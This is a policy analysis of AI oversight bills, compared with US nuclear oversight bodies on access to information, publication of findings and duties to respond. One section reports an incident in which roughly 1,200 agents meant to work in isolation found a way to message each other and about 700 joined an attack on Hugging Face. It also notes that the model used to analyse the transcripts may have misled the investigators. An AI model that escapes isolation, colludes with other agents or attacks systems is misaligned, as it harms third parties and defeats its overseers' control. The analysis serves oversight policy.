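
### Access under the AI bills

The main California and federal texts differ most in who receives the information. The two AI boards that most resemble the nuclear committees would have received the least information.

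| Law or bill | Holder | What the holder may see | When | Fine for refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Private auditor | Unredacted materials needed for the audit | Every year | None, unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 1047 | Attorney General | Unredacted safety protocol and audit report | On request | As above |
| SB 1047 | Board of Frontier Models | Nothing by right | – | – |
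| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Fixed deadlines | Up to $1 million per violation |
| S.5061 | National Security Agency | The model, including its weights | 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day |
| S.5061 | AI Risk Board | Threat information from intelligence agencies | When appropriate | None |
| FRONTIER Act | IVO | Unredacted records, staff and systems | On request | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
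| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary | The IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials | On request | None |

#### SB 1047's auditors and SB 53's reports

The bill that the California Legislature passed in 2024 would have given the most access to private auditors, who could have seen any unredacted materials they needed to check a developer's compliance. The bill did not mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted safety protocol and the auditor's report.

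The Board of Frontier Models could not have demanded anything from a developer. It would have approved the auditing rules, so it could have insisted that they require auditors to interview engineers. But it would have had to judge how well the rules worked from the redacted audit reports that developers published. The bill exempted the Attorney General's full copies from public-records requests, so the board could not have obtained them that way.

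A developer that simply kept an auditor out would have risked little in fines. The bill's main fine, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. To act against a refusal alone, the Attorney General would mainly have had to rely on a court order.

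SB 1047 would have provided two sources of information that a developer could not easily block. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to keep records on customers capable of training a covered model, and give those records to the Attorney General on request. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even about a model it did not cover.

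SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed, relies on reports from developers. They must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not let the Office inspect a company's systems or run its models.

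Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, assess the law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their account, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what the companies claim. They support this approach but think California still has to ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents and to build up its capacity for evaluation. (One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another now works at Anthropic.)

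Officials have little power to check what companies report. An official can notice that a company's quarterly summary contradicts its published framework, but has no right to read the test logs and so may never learn that the summary left out a test with unfavorable results.

#### Warner's July bill

The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (S.5061; Warner, 2026) would require developers to give the National Security Agency their frontier models, including the weights and any software needed to run them, 21 days before release. The September bill for an AI Safety Board sets the period at 45 days.

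With the weights, the agency could test a model for as long as it wanted, without the developer watching or limiting the number of questions. It would also have to protect another copy of the weights, which foreign spies would want to steal. The bill does not entitle the agency to the developer's test results, internal messages or staff, so it might find a dangerous ability without learning whether the company already knew.

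The AI Risk Board would not get access to companies' models. The Director of National Intelligence would have to give it information about cybersecurity threats, in classified briefings if necessary, but that is the only information it would be guaranteed. The Board could hold closed meetings to discuss a company's proprietary information, but no company would have to provide any.

Outsiders would have better access to models than the Board in one respect. The National Security Agency would have to run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could try frontier models before release. A power company could test whether a new model can break into its control systems. Other federal agencies could pay to use the test-bed, so NIST could perhaps arrange a session for the Risk Board. It seems odd to make the Board rely on NIST's goodwill when its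 main task is to identify dangerous capabilities. A sentence giving the Board access to the test-bed and the results would fix this.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would grant the access rights closest to DNFSB's. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would give an IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and to any other information reasonably necessary for its work. This access would extend to models that a company uses only internally.

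The developer could impose security and confidentiality measures only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The yearly auditors would have similar access, but a developer could make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies.

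"Reasonably necessary" is weaker than the wording in DNFSB's statute, which lets the Board decide what is necessary. A developer could argue that an IVO does not need a particular chat log, and a court might take months to decide. Because the IVO depends on the developer for its fees, it might drop the request before the court rules.

The government would mostly see what the IVO saw. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials, but the bill does not give them the IVO's general right to question staff or examine systems. The fine of up to $1 million a day applies to specific duties, which include giving the IVO access but not giving officials the unredacted materials. The omission may be a drafting mistake, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the duty. The expert panels, which most resemble ACRS, would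 have no access rights of their own.

Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary, without being asked, a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule with the Under Secretary. Besides filing the 72-hour incident reports, any frontier developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

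### The price of a 30-day refusal

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue refuses access for 30 days. For Warner's bill, assume it releases a model without giving it to the National Security Agency, and the Attorney General sends a notice of violation the same day. The developer has seven days to correct the violation and is fined for the remaining 23. For the FRONTIER Act, assume it denies its IVO access for all 30 days, and a court treats this as one continuing violation.

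| | Warner's S.5061 | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily fine | At least $100,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Days counted | 23 | 30 |
| Total | At least $2.3 million | Up to $30 million |
| Share of $5 billion | 0.046 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Equivalent revenue | About 4 hours | About 2 days |

The real gap could be smaller, because the $2.3 million is a minimum and the $30 million a maximum. Warner's bill sets no upper limit. It is also unclear whether the penalty covers the seven days if a developer doesn't use them to comply. If it does, the minimum rises to $3 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could impose a higher total if it treated refusals of records, staff and systems as separate violations.

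Neither sum would matter much to a company of this size, which earns about $417 million a month. The FRONTIER Act would hurt smaller companies somewhat more. Its $5 billion threshold for needing an IVO covers 36 months, so a developer just above it might earn $1.7 billion a year, and $30 million would be about 1.8 percent of that.

Court orders are probably the stronger threat. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal Attorney General or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the IVO reports could ask for one. A company that ignored the order would be defying a judge as well as accumulating fines. Under Warner's bill, a developer could use the seven days to avoid the fine only by withdrawing the model from the market and handing it to the agency. For a popular product, withdrawal would cost far more than $100,000 a day.

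Warner's fine is also not based on the duty it enforces, which is to hand over the model. It is based on the number of days the model is on the market "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the National Security Agency would issue after testing. A developer that handed over its model ten days late might keep owing money until the agency finished writing its advice, while one that refused access but had not yet released the model would owe nothing. Counting the days without access would be simpler and fairer.

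### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders study how its agents had behaved, although they had no legal right of access. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

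*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access to OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators were originally to have two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

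Within those limits, OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models free of charge to analyse the material.

They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or put questions to the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement also ruled out several subjects that a safety board would probably have put first, including:

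- how training had produced the behaviour;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked;
- whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate.

The return visits improved the investigators' understanding of what had happened. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", a term they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra data, because the investigators had no way to require it.

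The shortage of time also made the findings less reliable. Three people could not read such long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators also acknowledged that working by invitation put pressure on them, because a harsh investigation might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they got anything important wrong. But an inspector with a legal right to return would not have had to worry about losing access.

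Readers of the report's LessWrong version disagreed about how much credit OpenAI should get. One called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back. A third wanted outsiders to have access like the National Transportation Safety Board's after a plane crash, required by law when an incident is serious enough. METR had already asked companies to log such incidents and have the worst investigated, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

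#### Which laws would have opened the door

Warner's bill would not have helped in the Hugging Face incident. Its requirement to hand over models 21 days before release would not have applied to the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as "an internal-only research model prototype that was not intended for release". The National Security Agency would have received GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but not the transcripts that showed what the agents did. The fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also depends on release.

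SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours if a covered model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but it would probably have led to little beyond that report. An auditor might have read some of the model's transcripts at the next yearly audit, but only as far as they were relevant to compliance with the act.

SB 53 was in force when the break-in happened, but it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI might have had to report the agents' behaviour under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers. Even then, the state would have received OpenAI's account but would have had no right to check it.

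Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly have gone further. It counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and lets the Under Secretary order a special assessment afterwards. OpenAI's IVO could have demanded the transcripts, interviewed the engineers and examined the systems that the agents had compromised. OpenAI could not have limited the IVO to seven questions or set a cutoff of 13 July.

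The act might still not have covered the prototype, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and OpenAI withheld some details of the training. The IVO would also have had to show that restarting a model OpenAI had locked away was reasonably necessary. Investigators might have restarted it to test whether the agents would do the same thing under slightly different instructions, which seems a good enough reason. Only OpenAI's IVO would have had this right, so METR and Redwood would still have needed an invitation unless the IVO had hired them as subcontractors.

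## The right to publish findings

An outside reviewer can see everything and still change nothing if the findings stay in a filing cabinet. A publication power is the right to make findings public without the consent of the body or company under review. Nuclear and AI oversight handle publication in four ways:

- The reviewer publishes. DNFSB posts its own letters, recommendations and inspectors' reports.
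- The recipient has to publish. ACRS sends its reports on reactor applications to the NRC, which by law must make them public.
- The company under review publishes a redacted copy, with the sensitive parts blacked out. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act both take this approach.
- The findings stay inside the government, apart from whatever officials tell the company. The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 have mostly worked this way.

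The choice determines who can delay or soften a finding. The DNFSB decides how to word its findings and when to publish them. The ACRS also decides how to word its findings, and the NRC cannot suppress them. A company that redacts its own assessor's report controls much of what the public reads about it, within limits that someone else has to enforce.

### What publication adds to advice

An adviser cannot make anyone follow its advice, but publishing that advice makes it harder to ignore. An official who rejects a public letter has to defend the decision to people who have read it. Some of those readers have powers the adviser lacks. An insurer can refuse cover, a union can sue and a senator can hold a hearing.

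A public letter also stays on the record. In September 2025 ACRS advised NRC inspectors to be especially vigilant about the steam generators at Palisades, a Michigan nuclear plant preparing to restart, and it repeated the advice in December. The inspectors do not have to comply, but they know that anyone will be able to find the warning if a generator leaks.

Publication has drawbacks too. Members may write more cautiously when they expect lawyers to read every line, and companies may volunteer less information. In AI, people can also use a precise account of how a safeguard fails to defeat it.

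### The Fermi reactor

ACRS reports are public because of a dispute over one reactor. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison, applied to build the Enrico Fermi plant on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The plant was to be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and would be cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers had little experience with the type. Two months earlier, the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test, and engineers did not yet fully understand why.

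The committee reported in June that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. One worry was that melted fuel might collect and start a runaway reaction. The members wanted more experiments before anyone relied on the design, but they did not call it hopeless.

The AEC did not release the letter, but one of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, told a congressional committee about it. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, and Michigan's governor both asked for copies. The AEC offered the letter to Anderson's committee on condition that it stay confidential, but Anderson refused. On 4 August the AEC issued the construction permit.

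The AEC argued that the safety questions could wait until the company applied for an operating licence, because a construction permit did not allow it to run the reactor. The United Auto Workers and two other unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court accepted the AEC's reasoning in 1961 by seven votes to two. But refusing a licence becomes much harder after a company has spent years and a great deal of money on a plant.

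The argument also did not justify withholding the letter. If the doubts could safely wait, the AEC could have published them and explained why they could wait. Hiding them made a defensible decision look like a cover-up and gave Congress a reason to step in.

The law of 2 September 1957 made it mandatory to publish the committee's reports on power reactors, except for classified parts, and to hold a public hearing on each application. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice, but no longer without the public knowing.

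The Fermi case is strong evidence that secrecy can damage an agency, but weaker evidence that publication makes reactors safer. The company built the plant, and in October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. Engineers had added the plate late in the design as a safety measure, so this was not simply the accident the committee had warned about ten years earlier.

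### What the nuclear bodies publish now

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards now works largely in the open. It published the agenda for its 3 and 4 December 2025 meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 18 November. According to the committee, several members of the public spoke about the Palisades nuclear plant. Their comments are in the transcript, and the committee's staff sent them to the NRC team handling the plant's restart.

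The committee planned to wait until drafts were public before writing its letters on several rules the NRC was rewriting under Executive Order 14300. This lets readers compare the criticism with the text, but the committee gives its formal view only after the staff have committed to a draft.

DNFSB has more control over what it publishes. It still publishes its inspectors' reports even though it has too few members to issue a recommendation, so publication is one of the few powers it has left. The law requires the Board to publish any recommendation promptly after the Energy Secretary receives it. If the danger is imminent or severe, the recommendation also goes to the president, and the Board publishes it after the president receives it. The government cannot use this advance notice to stop publication.

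The Board may not publish classified information. It must also follow the Energy Secretary's rules on sensitive nuclear information that is not classified, such as certain details of a plant's security. This gives the Energy Department some say over what the Board publishes about it. This is hard to avoid at a weapons site, but letting an AI developer write the secrecy rules for its own assessor would be much harder to justify.

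### Redacted reports in the AI bills

The AI bills mostly leave publication to the developer, or don't require it at all.

| Law or bill | What becomes public | Who releases it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Developer | None stated for the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, regular reports | Summary and redacted copy of each audit or IVO assessment | Developer | 30 days |
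| FRONTIER Act, urgent IVO reports | Nothing required | – | – |
| S.5061, AI Risk Board | Notice of meetings; no express duty to publish findings | The Board | Set by the Board |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yearly report | State oversight office | Yearly |

SB 1047 would have allowed redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that other laws keep confidential. The Attorney General could have compared the public copy with the original and gone to court over an excessive redaction, but the bill required no one to check. The Board of Frontier Models would have had no findings of its own to publish.

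The bill did contain one real power to publish, in its section on whistleblowers. The text the California Legislature passed let the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner release an employee's complaint, or a summary of it, if they concluded that this would serve the public interest. They had to remove confidential material and anything likely to endanger the public, but they did not need the developer's consent. An engineer's warning about a model could have reached the public even if the yearly auditor had missed the problem.

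#### The FRONTIER Act's 30 days

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary for AI Security and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone it down before the government saw it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The list of permitted redactions is longer than California's. It covers trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security and personal information. A company would have to describe what it had removed and why. The exemption for risk-prevention mechanisms is the worrying one, because an IVO exists mainly to find out whether those mechanisms work. A company could publish the finding that its safeguards are inadequate but redact nearly everything a reader would need to judge how inadequate they are.

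Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives does not expressly let the Under Secretary order the company to release the passage. But a company could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a properly redacted copy, so one that lost the review would have good reason to comply. The bill does not provide for this kind of review for the yearly audits.

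Journalists and researchers could not start a review. They also could not get the missing passages through the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts assessment reports and their supporting materials. That exemption is reasonable for a description of how to steal a model's weights, but less so for a passage the company blacked out because it was embarrassing. Outsiders have no way to tell why a given passage was removed.

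A worse gap is that the bill does not require anyone to tell the public when an IVO finds that its earlier approval is no longer valid. The IVO must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. Suppose an IVO files a favourable report on 1 March, and the developer publishes it by the end of the month. On 10 April the IVO discovers that the model can do something dangerous that the first tests missed. Its next regular report might not be due until 1 September, and the developer would have until 1 October to publish it. For almost six months the public could be reading an approval that the IVO had already withdrawn. A one-sentence public notice of the withdrawal would fix this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

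Emergency orders have a similar gap. The Commerce Secretary would have to publish a final order restricting a model, redacted if necessary, but not the provisional order that comes before it, which can last up to 45 days. Congress would get a copy of either order within three days.

The bill also offers employees less than SB 1047 did. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, points out that the text dropped the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' earlier draft, although it lets any member of the public report incidents through a confidential channel. Employees could use the channel, but the bill would not protect them if they did.

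### Closed meetings and optional reports

Warner's AI Risk Board would normally have to announce its meetings and keep minutes, but it could meet in private whenever the Commerce Secretary determined that the discussion involved classified information, threats, sensitive cybersecurity flaws, proprietary business information or anything else exempt from public disclosure. Nearly every useful conversation about a frontier model involves at least one of these. The Secretary, whose department also promotes American business, would decide whether to close each such meeting.

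Closed meetings would matter less if the Board had to publish its conclusions. The Board would write best practices and evaluation methods, but the U.S. Senate bill does not expressly require it to publish them or any dissent by its members.

S.5061 would allow more disclosure about accidents. It would create a public database of AI safety and security incidents, drawn from news reports and voluntary submissions. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing an incident and keep the affected parties anonymous unless they agreed to be named. The bill does not specify whether a developer counts as an affected party. If it does, readers might learn that a model had broken into a hospital's network without learning whose model it was.

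The yearly report from New York's oversight office can show whether the industry as a whole is getting more careful, but it will usually come too late to affect a particular release.

CAISI has no comparable duty and publishes what it chooses. In 2024, under its original name, it released the joint British and American test of Claude and a similar one of OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so the centre didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation and could be blunt. It has a reason to be more tactful about an American company whose next model it hopes to test early. When it publishes nothing about a new release, outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing, ran no test or kept the results private.

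### The senators' complaint about secret standards

The government can also restrict a model without publishing its reasons. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Officials and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

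This account comes from a letter by Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, which Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They wrote that the concern later turned out to be "a narrow jailbreak finding". They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but argued that "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions can also do harm. Customers who can't predict when an American model will become unavailable may switch to a Chinese one.

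The senators gave the administration 30 days to send an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what standards it uses to restrict a model, which officials are responsible, and what role, if any, outside experts have in designing the benchmark. They also asked how it complies with freedom-of-information law when recording the changes it privately asks companies to make.

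The senators' request was modest, although they belong to the opposition and had an interest in making the administration look chaotic. The department could have announced on 12 June that testers had found a narrow jailbreak, without describing it. A body like ACRS might also have told Anthropic's customers, in a public letter, whether independent experts thought the jailbreak justified so drastic an order.

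### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the flaws are mathematical and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

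The public had already had a confusing week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) gives the sequence of events. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a different, theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged organizations to start moving to those newer standards faster immediately. In a separate statement that day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice, however, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true, since a serious threat need not be immediate, but neither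 notice made that clear, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

A word-for-word copy of ACRS's duty to publish would have given a bad result whether or not it applied. ACRS's duty begins when a company applies for a permit, and neither developer had applied for anything or released the models, so it would not have applied. If it had, the only exception would have been for classified information. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a mathematical attack discovered by a private company is not automatically secret. A literal reading might have obliged the board to publish the attack.

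An AI board would therefore need a further exception for technical details that would help an attacker. To stop the exception from swallowing the duty, the board could separate the finding into parts and release each when its publication would do more good than harm:

| Part of the finding | Who should get it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, including the methods | Government cryptographers and a few outside reviewers | At once |
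| How urgent the threat is, which standards are safe, what to do | The public | With the first official warning |
| The month of each discovery and of the report to the government | The public | With the first official warning |
| The affected algorithms | The public | When critical systems have switched, or attackers seem to know |
| The methods | The public | When most other systems have switched |

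The second row is the easiest to defend. The companies said on 5 December that the newer standards do not share the weaknesses. Publishing that sentence on 2 December would have given an attacker little information and spared hospitals and banks three days of wondering whether the recommended replacement was also broken.

The secrecy about dates is the least convincing part of the announcement. The companies said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without dates outsiders can't check whether that meant two days or two months. Exact dates might reveal how quickly an unreleased model found the flaws, but the month alone would reveal much less, and the board could give the exact dates to Congress.

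The arguments for and against naming the algorithms are more evenly balanced. Naming them would help organisations decide which systems to replace first. It would also show every hostile government with a capable model where to look, and a flaw is much easier to find once it is known to exist. The companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical ones earlier. A board could reasonably withhold the names until then, provided that it published a date for reviewing the decision and explained any extension.

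Anthropic had made a similar distinction in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks in detail: one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details gave attackers little help, and it let other cryptographers check the work.

Even a finding that stays secret has to be checked. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the discoverer of a complete break, such as the one on HAWK, can hand over the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. A subtler attack may need a computer-checked proof, and human experts still have to confirm that the proof is about the right statement. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) mentions a new Cryptography Incident Review Group that examines results found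 by AI. He also stresses that a publishable result, even a sensational one, is very different from one that breaks real traffic. A board could ask such a group to review the attack in confidence and then publish who checked it and which kind of result it was.

The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of these flaws is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. A board would add a third party with no product to sell and no administration to protect, but also perhaps a dozen people who could leak the attack or have their computers hacked. That risk is a good reason to give the methods to only two or three members, but it doesn't justify letting the companies and the administration decide alone what the public hears.

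None of this would happen under the AI bills as drafted. If the discovery had overturned an IVO's earlier approval of a model, the FRONTIER Act would have required an urgent report to the Under Secretary but no public disclosure. Warner's Risk Board could have discussed the flaws in a closed session. S.5061 would require the Director of National Intelligence to report within 90 days on whether AI's faster discovery of software flaws changes the case for disclosing them. That report would go to the congressional intelligence committees, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

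## Advice, duties to respond and the power to stop a model

What happens after a reviewer publishes a finding depends on the reviewer's authority. That authority has five levels in the nuclear and AI cases, from advice that nobody has to answer to an order that stops a model.

| Level of authority | Nuclear | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice the recipient may ignore | ACRS | CAISI, Warner's AI Risk Board, New York's office, the EU's scientific panel, the FRONTIER Act's expert panels |
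| Advice the recipient must answer | DNFSB | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
| Setting or approving rules and standards | NRC | SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, the commission cut from SB 813, Warner's AI Safety Board |
| Permission before operation or release | NRC | The regulator proposed in the MONITOR Act |
| An order to stop | NRC | The Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, the AI Safety Review Office under S.5616, the European Commission |

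In the AI column, outside experts appear only in the first three rows, and only government officials have the power to refuse or stop a model.

### Advice that nobody has to answer

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) can only advise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may reject its advice on a new reactor, but the law does not let the NRC skip the committee's review. The NRC staff publishes replies to the committee as a matter of agency practice, since the Atomic Energy Act sets no deadline for answering it.

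Advice about AI models is usually not tied to a licensing process. Under S.5061, the National Security Agency would test a model and then share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the bill would not require government approval before release or make a company fix what the tests found. It also has no procedure for settling disagreements about the results. If the agency discovered that a model could break into power stations, the developer could still release it the next day.

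OpenAI's June blueprint has a similar weakness. It would require testing by CAISI before release, but Khan notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the check would therefore depend on how many testers CAISI had. With its small budget, CAISI might often miss the deadline.

#### The European Union's scientific panel

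The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a formal way to raise an alarm. Article 68 creates a scientific panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission chooses up to 60 members, who must be independent of the companies that provide AI models.

Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the legal test for systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

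The Commission may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But under Article 90, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert; it does not have to open an investigation, and it has no deadline for explaining why it didn't.

The European panel is close to ACRS in its expertise and lack of authority, but differs mainly in what prompts it to act. ACRS reviews a reactor because a company has applied for a permit, whereas the panel must first suspect a problem with a model. The panel is therefore better suited to dangers that appear after a model's release, but is more likely to miss a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

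### The Energy Secretary's deadlines

The DNFSB cannot compel the Energy Secretary to follow its recommendations, but the Secretary must respond to them. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary has 45 days after the Board publishes a recommendation in the Federal Register to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and to describe what the department will do. The Board may allow up to 45 more days.

The Energy Secretary can reject any part of a recommendation, but must do so publicly and in writing. The Board must then either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it, and the Secretary has another 30 days to make a final decision. The Secretary can refuse again, but must publish the reasons for the decision and send them to committees of Congress.

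Within 90 days of the final decision, the department must send the Board a plan for implementing whatever the Secretary accepted. The Secretary can take another 45 days by explaining the delay to the Board and Congress. The department should finish the work within a year of submitting the plan, and must tell Congress if it needs longer. The Secretary can also report that a remedy is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would interfere with the supply of nuclear weapons.

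These deadlines are generous. The January 2024 recommendation, for example, concerned accidents such as a truck carrying radioactive material going off a cliff at Los Alamos. If a Secretary accepted a recommendation like that on day 45, the plan would be due by day 135 and the finished work by day 500, so trucks could keep using the cliff road for 16 months without anyone missing a deadline.

The law sets a shorter process for imminent or severe threats, but the Board still cannot close a building itself. The Board sends its recommendation to both the president and the Energy Secretary. The Secretary gives the president an opinion, and the president decides whether to accept the recommendation and must explain the decision to Congress.

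The duty to respond applies only when the Board issues a recommendation. The Board lost the power to do so in January 2026, so no new response deadlines can start.

### The FRONTIER Act's 30-day clock

The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO's advice a similar status, with much shorter deadlines. In the U.S. House text, the deadlines run from when the developer receives the IVO's report, which also goes to the Under Secretary for AI Security.

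Suppose that happens on 1 June, and the IVO has found that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are too weak. By 15 June the developer must describe in writing what it has done or will do to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 June at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 1 July the developer must send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the IVO's main findings, significant concerns and opinion.

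| Step | DNFSB | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft for comment | At least 30 days before the final version | None |
| First written answer | 45 days after publication, or up to 90 | Day 14 |
| Reviewer's verdict on the answer | Only if the Secretary rejects something; no fixed deadline | Day 21 |
| Last step in the exchange | Final decision 30 days after the Board reaffirms or revises | Filing with the Under Secretary on day 30 |
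| Detailed plan | 90 days after the final decision, or up to 135 | Part of the day-14 answer |
| Finished work | One year after the plan, or an explanation to Congress | No deadline |
| Severe danger | The president decides | Referral to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |

The shorter timetable suits the subject, since developers can change a model's safeguards much faster than the Energy Department can rebuild a plutonium plant. The day-21 opinion also improves on the nuclear procedure, because an IVO would have to judge every answer, including acceptances. DNFSB has to comment formally only when the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, so a vague acceptance can pass without a reply.

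The deadlines would be even shorter if an IVO withdrew an earlier approval. The developer would have seven days to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to assess the response. Both documents would have to reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the new report.

The bill is weaker on what happens after an inadequate reply. On 22 June the IVO might conclude that the developer's plan is inadequate, and the Under Secretary would know this by 1 July. But the section on IVOs sets a fine for developers that fail to reply, not expressly for those that reply and then fix nothing. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the developer had made the changes. The licensing rules must also address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might let the Under Secretary make some remedies compulsory, though the bill does not specify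 which ones.

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the IVO's regular report, but it does not have to publish its own answer or the IVO's opinion of that answer. By contrast, the Energy Secretary's replies to DNFSB appear in the Federal Register. A company might think harder before refusing if it knew its customers would read the refusal.

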